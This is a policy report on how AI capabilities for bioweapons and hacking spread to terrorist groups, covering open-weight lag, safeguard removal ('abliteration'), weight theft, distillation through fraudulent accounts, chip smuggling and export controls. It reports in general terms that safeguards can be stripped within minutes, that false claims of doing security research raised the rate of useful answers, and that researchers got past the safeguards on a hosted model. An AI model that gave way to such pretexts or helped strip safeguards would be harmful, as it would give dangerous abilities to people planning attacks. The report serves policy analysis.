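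AI has shown larger benefits in written tests. Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio reported in February 2026 that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. A good plan may still fail in the laboratory, where tacit knowledge matters. Written tests therefore probably overstate the practical help novices get, though they may be a better guide to what a trained biologist could gain.

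Average results among novices are also an imperfect guide to what a terrorist group could do, because a group can choose its most capable members and let them practise for months. Nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence. If recruits were as able as the participants, a group of 20 would have about a 70% chance of including at least one person who could finish it. The group would still have to complete the steps that the trial left out, and to work in secret without a supplied laboratory.

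Hong and co-authors ran their trial between June and August 2025, and developers released stronger models before the results came out. There appears to be no published trial of novices doing laboratory work with models released in 2026. Such trials are slow because cells take days to grow and participants need time, space and supervision, so the results will usually describe models that many users have already replaced.

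Developers assess newer models sooner, comparing their abilities with thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

This is consistent with the laboratory trial, because trained scientists in a well-resourced group may judge better than novices which of a model's suggestions to trust. But a threshold finding is a developer's judgement about its own product, usually based on written tests and expert opinion. Developers have commercial reasons to play down a danger, but they may also exaggerate one out of caution or to make a model seem powerful. A laboratory trial with experienced biologists would test Anthropic's claim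 more directly, but no one appears to have published one.

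## How fast AI capabilities spread

Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 concerned the model without its safeguards. The public cannot get that version because Anthropic runs Mythos 5 as a hosted model. A group that wants such abilities without the safeguards needs another way to obtain them. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, began to map the possible routes in August 2025 (*Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence*, 2025). Five of these routes matter most.

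| Route | What the group gets | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading published weights | A full copy that it can alter | Hardware to run the model |
| Stealing weights | A full copy of a hosted model | The developer's security |
| Distillation | Some of a hosted model's abilities | Many queries, a model to train and compute |
| Independent training | A new model | Chips, data and skilled staff |
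| Using a hosted model under a false identity | Answers, until the operator closes the account | Identity checks, refusals and monitoring |

### How far open-weight models lag

The easiest way to obtain an AI capability is to download a model, so it matters how soon open-weight models match closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, its researchers Edwards and Emberson reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, since January. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months, or about 7 points.

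The simplest way to calculate a lag is to subtract the date when a closed model first reached a score from the release date of an open-weight model that matched it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this with a different index. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached that score. But the best closed model by then scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long open-weight models would take to match it.

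Small errors in the scores can also change the estimated lag a lot. In Epoch's data, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. But the margin of error for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. A true score of 149 would put it about level with GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old, while 156 would put it about level with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was then two months old.

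The average can also hide a growing gap, because a lag's full length is known only once an open-weight model has caught up. The measured lag depends on the test. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and by roughly eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Some developers may have trained their models on public questions, which would make the lag on public tests look too short.

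*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, has the best figures for hacking. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole 32-step attack on a simulated company network, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore longer than AISI's overall estimate of four to seven months.

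In internal tests, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general lag at four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. The simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the results are better for comparing models than for predicting success against a real company.

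The gap may have widened again among the most capable models. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

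AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but four to seven months is short for that. Big software companies can issue a fix within days, but a hospital may run unpatched equipment for years.

### Removing safeguards

An open-weight model with its built-in refusals removed is often called "abliterated". Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, tested intact and abliterated models in 2026. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 for refusing terrorist requests, while an abliterated version scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. Across 13 models with removed or weakened safeguards, the share of requests that got a useful answer ranged from 87% to 92%, BNT News reports.

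In May 2026 the Financial Times reported a test in which safeguards were removed from open models within minutes. CBS News likewise reports that free tools can strip them from smaller models in minutes. Tech Against Terrorism found that someone now does this within three days of a model's release on average, compared with more than three weeks in 2024, according to Head Topics' *UN Group Warns Governments on AI Radicalization Risk*, a news aggregator's summary.

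By late September 2026, Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 repositories of models advertised as uncensored or without safeguards. That count is a poor guide to the number of dangerous models, because several repositories may hold versions of the same model and many of the models may be small. The benchmark measures whether a model provides what the user asked for, not whether the user could act on it.

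A developer can find out before release what its model would do without safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, then published it in August 2025 after concluding that the danger was not "substantially" greater. Such comparisons can justify a long series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last. Özcan and colleagues propose instead that developers publish weights only when they have credible evidence that they can effectively mitigate the risks.

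In 2024 Tamirisa and co-authors reported a method for making safeguards harder to remove, which withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. Later that year, Qi and co-authors found that small changes to the test could make this kind of defence fail.

Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model may work better than training the model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and co-authors filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with about seven billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such texts and did about as well on unrelated tests as models trained on unfiltered data. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, so a group with the right scientific papers might get around the filter. Filtering is less promising for hacking, because programmers need to understand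 software flaws to fix them.

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article on an earlier run of the Tech Against Terrorism benchmark, concludes that people can probably remove the safeguards from every open-weight model. It recommends that developers test how well a model resists this before releasing it. Passing such a test would be a useful condition for release, though methods invented later could still remove the safeguards from a model that passed.

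### Theft of weights

There appears to be no public record of an outsider stealing the weights of a leading hosted model, but weights have leaked after developers shared them with a limited group. Meta began giving researchers access to its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and someone posted the weights publicly about a week later. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of one of Mistral's models.

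Both leaks involved people with legitimate access, a risk that a developer can reduce by sharing the file with fewer people. Protection against a determined intruder is more expensive. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and concludes that protection against the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

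Few terrorist groups could match those states' ability to steal model weights, but they may not have to. A government could steal the weights and then lose them to a leak, or a criminal gang could steal and sell them. Models that are better at hacking may also help thieves break into the companies that store the weights.

One defence against the theft of model weights is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. Answers to users are short texts, so a developer can do this without disrupting normal service. At one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte file would take about 93 days instead of hours. Someone still has to notice the transfer in that time, and the limit doesn't help against a thief who carries the weights out on a disk.

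### Distillation and false accounts

A rival can copy some of a hosted model's abilities without access to its weights. The rival sends the model many requests, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers do this openly with their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with the help of its R1 reasoning model, to train much smaller models. One of these has only 1.5 billion parameters and can run on an ordinary laptop.

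In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. If each answer contained 2,000 tokens, or word fragments, and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000. A company could easily afford that, and so could some criminal groups, although they would also need a model to train and staff who could train it.

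Anthropic competes with these companies and supports restrictions on China's access to chips, so it has an interest in blaming their progress on copying. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability the copies gained. The Decoder says distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness on the hardest hacking tasks. This is plausible because a model can learn to imitate common answers without learning to solve new problems.

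When the copying company publishes its own weights, as Moonshot does, anyone may be able to download abilities that the original operator offered only behind account checks. So when an operator fails to catch false customers, those abilities can also spread to people who never had an account with it.

Accounts used for distillation should be easier to detect than a terrorist's account. Anthropic's figures imply an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, but together the accounts sent related requests on a huge scale, which can reveal a pattern. A terrorist might need only one account and a few dozen questions. An operator can ask for a passport, but a terrorist group can use a member with no criminal record or rent somebody else's account.

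Users can also lie about their purpose. Tech Against Terrorism sent 627 requests to standard models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The models gave useful answers to an average of 1.9% of requests when the supposed user declared a terrorist aim, and to 16.9% when the user claimed to be doing security research.

### A threshold that decays

A group that cannot copy a model might train its own. Rules on AI often use training compute to decide which models need attention, because it is easier to estimate than danger. The compute required for a given capability falls, however, as researchers find more efficient methods and better data. If efficiency improves g-fold a year, a capability that first took C₀ operations takes this many after t years:

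C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. The table shows the compute needed to reproduce that capability three years later. The figures are based on chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a 90-day training run and a rent of $2 per chip per hour.

| Case | Operations | Chips for 90 days | Chip rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 | $139 million |
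| After three years, g = 1.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | about 5,500 | $24 million |
| After three years, g = 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | about 1,200 | $5 million |
| After three years, g = 6 | 4.6 × 10²³ | about 150 | $0.6 million |

A rule that still applied only above 10²⁶ operations would miss the capability in all three later cases. Regulators could lower the threshold every year, but then they would have to supervise far more developers and guess g correctly. If they divided the threshold by three each year while efficiency improved sixfold a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

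Published estimates of g vary widely. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match an early image-recognition system had halved every 16 months, a g of about 1.7. For language models between 2012 and 2023, Ho and co-authors (2024) estimated a halving time of eight months, or a g of about 2.8. Their 95% interval of five to 14 months corresponds to a g of 1.8 to 5.3. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4 in January 2025. A g of 6 is above most of these estimates, but they may not fully reflect newer methods of training models after the initial stage.

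Efficiency also need not improve equally for everyone. Gundlach and co-authors (2025) found that most of the gains they could explain depended on scale and were much smaller for small models. If so, a group with a few hundred chips would benefit less than the formula predicts. The estimates by Ho and co-authors are also based on how well models predict text, which may improve at a different rate from their ability to plan a cyberattack.

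In Epoch's data, training compute is only loosely related to capability. Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-120b was trained with 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a quarter of the compute used for GPT-4, which was released more than two years earlier. Yet gpt-oss-120b scores 141 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scores about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three months earlier and used about eight times as much compute. General efficiency cannot have improved eightfold in three months, so the two companies must have differed in their methods, their data or how much they learned from other models.

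A threshold of 10²⁶ operations may even miss leading models when they are new. Epoch estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. A regulator who relied on such estimates would have supervised Grok 4 but not GPT-5, although GPT-5 scores slightly higher. Epoch labels both estimates as speculative, and the margins of error on the two scores overlap.

The threshold still helps identify the few developers most likely to produce a new capability first, but it is much worse at stopping others from reproducing that capability years later. At g = 3, the compute needed falls from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years, and at g = 6 in about two and a half.

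### What stays physical

A training run with 32,000 chips takes a large building and tens of megawatts of electricity. Smugglers have moved some advanced chips past export controls, but a clandestine group could hardly assemble and power 32,000 of them unnoticed. Training a new leading model will probably remain out of reach for nearly all non-state actors other than AI companies.

Running a published model takes far less hardware than training one. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has just enough memory for a one-terabyte model. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but customers can rent them by the hour. An eight-billion-parameter model such as Llama 3.1 8B fits on a good laptop.

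In AISI's tests, a long attempt on its simulated network cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A thousand attempts with V4-Pro would cost about $1,200. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and a group that ran the model on its own machines might pay more. A group's compute limits how many copies it can run at once, which matters if it is attacking thousands of companies but not if it wants advice on a single attack.

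*Guardrails Under Test* recommends extending obligations to inference providers, the companies that run models for customers. This could restore some of the control that a developer loses when it publishes a large model. It would not cover users who run models on their own servers. It would also require providers to monitor what their customers do, a serious drawback for businesses that chose an open-weight model for privacy.

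The trials with novices suggest that laboratory work is also still a physical obstacle to making biological weapons. The main remaining obstacles to hacking are compute and the victim's defences.

### Recorded misuse

The clearest accounts of terrorist use concern hosted models. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. They described using leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, study failed attacks and learn how to arm drones. One former commander said that trial and error can kill you, whereas AI "gives you accuracy". The article also reports that Yemen's Houthis used Anthropic's Claude Code to write guidance software for a rocket.

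These interviews are valuable because they describe what fighters did, which a benchmark cannot. But they depend on the memories of former members, and nobody can rerun the attacks without AI to see what difference it made. According to the article, these uses have not yet led to the mass-casualty attacks that AI safety experts fear.

Tech Against Terrorism has counted 30 AI-assisted plots that together killed more than 70 people, according to The National's *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (2026). One was a car bombing near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people. A member of the group behind it had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives. The count does not show how many of these deaths would have happened without AI.

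Known criminal use follows a similar pattern. RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* notes that most documented activity has involved closed models, and cites 2026 reports by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on malware, stolen credentials and a Cambodian fraud network. Google assessed with high confidence that criminals had used AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw, which they planned to exploit on a large scale.

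That pattern partly reflects who can observe the misuse. OpenAI can search its logs and publish what it finds, but a developer whose model runs on a criminal's own server has no logs to search. Tech Against Terrorism's October report found no evidence of use by terrorists or extremist groups apart from one extremist chatbot, according to CBS News. Since the organisation had already counted 30 plots, this finding presumably refers to models without safeguards. The absence of other cases could mean that terrorists find hosted models more convenient, that they use models without safeguards in secret, or both.

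UN researchers are worried about the trend even though these cases are few. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, Lopez Conte (2026) describes a growing risk that malicious non-state actors will acquire open models and argues that policy has not kept pace. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, has said that armed groups already use AI for planning, operations and logistics, according to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026).

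*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may happen. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Red Fort bombing falls below this threshold on The National's figures. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards, because an operator that combines refusals, filters and user monitoring can make consistent misuse quite difficult.

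CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and the evidence so far fits gradual change better than a sudden leap. The Boko Haram interviews suggest that small improvements can still kill people. They are also harder to regulate, because a question about repairing a drone or crossing a trench on a motorcycle looks harmless by itself.

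### Developers that keep their weights

Some developers that used to publish the weights of their best models now withhold them. The think tank CNAS discussed signs of this in October 2026 in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, but Epoch lists Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's servers. Epoch also lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through the developer's servers, although Alibaba published the weights of a leading Qwen model in 2025.

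A company may withhold a model's weights partly for safety, but it can also earn more when customers have to reach the model through its servers. Commercial motives can change quickly, so this restraint is less dependable than a legal duty. Moonshot and Z.ai have continued to publish weights, and one capable publisher is enough to keep the lag short.

The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models are not inherently more dangerous and that restrictions would harm innovation and liberty. Open weights have benefits, such as letting a hospital run a model without sending patient data to anyone. Most known cases of misuse involve closed models, which also gives the argument some support. But if attackers turn to an open model such as GLM-5.2, its developer, Z.ai, cannot withdraw the copies they have downloaded.

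## Enforcement already applied to AI chips, models and developers

Governments can still act on the chips that run models, unpublished weights, accounts with hosted models, and developers, and they have tried all four since 2022. Most of these attempts are export controls under American law. They mainly target China, and terrorist groups are at most a secondary target. Even so, they show how developers, chip sellers and smugglers react when a government restricts AI.

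### Chip controls and smuggling

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the controls a year later in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first version covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia, the leading supplier, made versions for China with slower connections. The 2023 version ignores the connections and relies mainly on total processing performance (TPP):

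TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers. Multiplying those two figures gives its total processing performance (TPP), about 15,800. Chips designed for data centres need a licence if their TPP is 4,800 or more. The controls also apply to most of the Middle East and to any company with a parent in China, wherever that company is, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

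American policy has also loosened at times. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. The newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

Smugglers have still moved many chips, but estimates of how many depend heavily on the method. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases with a probabilistic model. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) added up the chips in indictments and investigative reporting, and separately estimated a total that includes undetected smuggling. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, used its own model of where AI chips are made and where they end up, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. In the table, one H100-equivalent is the computing power of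 one H100.

| Estimate of chips smuggled to China | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, documented cases | To the end of 2025 | Nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI, total | To the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | "Recent years", as of November 2026 | Chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts |

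Epoch AI's lower bound is the firmest of these figures because it roughly equals the documented cases, though those include indictments, which are only accusations. Tom's Hardware converts the SemiAnalysis figure into 1.5 to 2.1 million chips by dividing it by the power rating of a single chip. If SemiAnalysis also counted the rest of the server and cooling, at perhaps 1.4 kilowatts per chip in total, the number would be about 1.1 million.

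Trade records provide a separate check on chip smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a sixfold difference is hard to explain by bookkeeping.

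Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware, in *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that diversion is less than half of one percent, based on recent court cases. But court cases include only the diversion prosecutors have found, and a small share of Nvidia's worldwide sales can be a large share of China's AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute would be about a third of China's total.

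Chip smugglers use methods similar to those of the Khan network. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in connection with the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, of which $510 million worth allegedly went on to China. The prosecutors say the defendants showed auditors substitute servers with labels moved from the real ones. An inspector who counts boxes and reads serial numbers can therefore miss a diversion that a test of the machines would reveal. In a Taiwanese case, the accused allegedly declared Japan as the destination of 130 servers bound for China, and 74 of them reached China.

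Small purchases are even harder to notice. C4ADS, an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, found 56 chips worth $1.7 million that had reached Chinese institutions as part of larger contracts with many suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Lava, an Israeli security firm, identified 32 banned chips in China Telecom's network but could not tell where they were. It found them through Nvidia's monitoring software, which operators sometimes leave open to the internet.

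Thirty-two chips fill four servers, and a group needs only one server to run a large open-weight model. It can avoid smuggling by renting a server by the hour or buying one from a supplier in a country that needs no licence, as Aum Shinrikyo could have done in Japan. So the chip controls could not keep AI from a small group, although they do make it harder for anyone in China to assemble the tens of thousands of chips that a leading model requires.

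The controls may have a more useful indirect effect, because the Chinese developers that publish weights need chips too. If the controls halved the compute available to Moonshot or Z.ai, better training methods would make up for the loss in about 14 months if training efficiency improved 1.8-fold a year, eight months if it improved 3-fold, and five if it improved 6-fold. The models that a group can download might arrive that much later. This assumes that compute is what limits those developers and that they can't replace the missing chips with Chinese ones.

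### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can also leave the chips in another country and use them over the internet. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. The Singapore company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers and rented them to Chinese customers such as Alibaba. Renting out the chips was not clearly illegal, but American authorities also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling.

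Their investigation has been slow. The Commerce Department opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, and the case later went to the Justice Department, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. In November 2026, the treasury secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to the company. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The United States has more capacity to enforce export controls than almost any other country, so this delay fits the view that enforcement depends on political interest better than the view that it depends on capacity.

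The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the new rule within days, on 15 November, and, unusually, credited the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from restricted countries. These are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

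That threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 750 of them would take more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about six months to match the training of gpt-oss-120b. A customer below the threshold therefore could not train a leading model in a reasonable time, but could train a fairly good smaller one. A customer also can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work across sites that operate as one system, because the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres.

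The rule is enforced mainly through customer checks. The supplier has to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier is treated as knowing about the forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) describes missing information more mildly, as a warning sign that the supplier must resolve before shipping. Under either reading, a supplier gains nothing by not asking. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers a customer from an unrestricted country that trains or provides models for a Chinese customer.

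The duties continue after delivery. If a data centre in Japan takes on a large Chinese customer next year, its operator needs authorisation for chips it already has. Centres that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the supplier reports the arrangement. That exemption may be difficult to police because the same chips can be switched from ranking videos to training a language model within a day.

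The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because of the risk of diversion. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must report each month what they sent, how much and to whom. Holland & Knight also lists a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. Commerce may respond to tolerated evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies, which would give a trading hub a reason to stop it. Malaysia has said it will not let itself be used to get around export controls, and it is investigating whether chips were re-exported.

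It is uncertain whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had the authority for all this. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed that bill, but it has not become law. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the agency's claims about past arrangements contestable.

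BIS seems to have a strong legal case when an exporter ships a chip knowing what the buyer will do with it, because end-use controls have worked that way for decades. The case is weaker when a foreign operator accepts a new customer and no chip moves. BIS treats this change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", a phrase that usually describes an item changing hands. China also objects on political grounds, calling the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

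A terrorist group would rent too few chips for the rule to affect it. The threshold is more than 90 times the eight chips it needs, and applies only to companies from restricted countries. The customer checks might help the police trace a suspect's rented server afterwards, if the data centre's records include the real user. But the checks concern who owns the customer, so they wouldn't provide the information about how a group was using the chips that would be needed to stop it.

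### The short life of category 4E091

The November rule also removed category 4E091, the only American export category for model weights. The outgoing Biden administration had created it in January 2025 through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The category covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions for close allies.

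The category excluded published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a controlled model's weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them, even though publication would make them easier for terrorists to get. Lesswrong's *The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that the exclusions left most open development outside the controls.

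The exclusion for weaker models was more sensible, since requiring a licence for a file does little good when a group can download something better. But the category shrank whenever somebody published a stronger model, so a Chinese company could end the American control on a file by publishing a better one. Suppose that developers release one closed model above the compute threshold each month, each better than the last, and that the best open-weight model matches the closed ones of four months earlier. The category would then cover only about the four newest closed models.

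It is also hard to say which of two models is weaker, because a closed model may be worse than an open one at mathematics but better at hacking. If the closed model were weaker overall, a rule based on general ability would exempt its weights from controls even though it is the more dangerous model for hacking.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but two days before that deadline BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. There is therefore no evidence of how developers would have behaved under it.

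If BIS had enforced the category, the main benefit against small groups would probably have been that fewer companies held each model's weights, since known leaks have come from people with legitimate access. A licence officer could also have asked how a foreign partner planned to store the weights. But licensing covers only the transfers that companies apply to make, so it would not have screened out thieves. Developers of leading closed models also already had commercial reasons not to hand over their weights.

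### The order to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department tried to control access to a hosted model. Researchers had reportedly found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's newest models, exposing the models' full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. An American company raised this with senior officials, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

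On 12 June, Lutnick signed a letter telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5, or to provide them to any foreign person, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter used an "is informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company without publishing a rule. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone, including Americans, because it could not verify its users' nationality in real time (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

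A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Three days later, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved its use by American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This resembled the Wassenaar exemptions for defenders, but covered only organisations the government had picked. Commerce withdrew the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

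The legal question was whether Anthropic exports anything when a person abroad queries its model and gets an answer. American rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export, but a user of a hosted model never receives its weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using a hosted model to cloud computing, which BIS had treated as a service outside its rules. BIS took the same view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

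Commerce could reply that access does transfer something, because a rival can distil the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's counterexample is that giving machine-readable object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. This would suit a rule against terrorists better, since it depends on the information the user receives. But Lutnick's letter was about the models themselves and did not identify any such items.

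The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, to cover foreigners everywhere. Commerce seems to have had the weaker case. The early withdrawal means the lawsuit may never produce a ruling on the question, and the November rule raises a similar issue about rented chips. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead define the worrying models by their technical features and list them in a temporary control category. This would at least tell other developers whether the controls cover their models.

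Unlike the chip and weight controls, the shutdown would have stopped a small group that relied on these models. It took effect quickly and worldwide because Anthropic ran the servers. It also cut off every legitimate user, including people who could have used the models to find and fix flaws in their own software. A ban limited to foreigners would have cut off fewer legitimate users, though a Canadian hospital would still have lost access. It would also have been less effective, since it would not have stopped an American extremist. As Khawam points out, a developer loses control of a model once its weights are published, so a similar letter about such a model would have come too late.

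### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on developers of any nationality who offer their models in the EU. It is binding in all 27 member states and comes closer than any American measure to combining reporting duties with inspections. Its duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

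The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and its developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer can contest the classification. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, and may need to, because training a capable model such as gpt-oss-120b took only about half as many operations.

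Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models and the computers that hold them against intruders, and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

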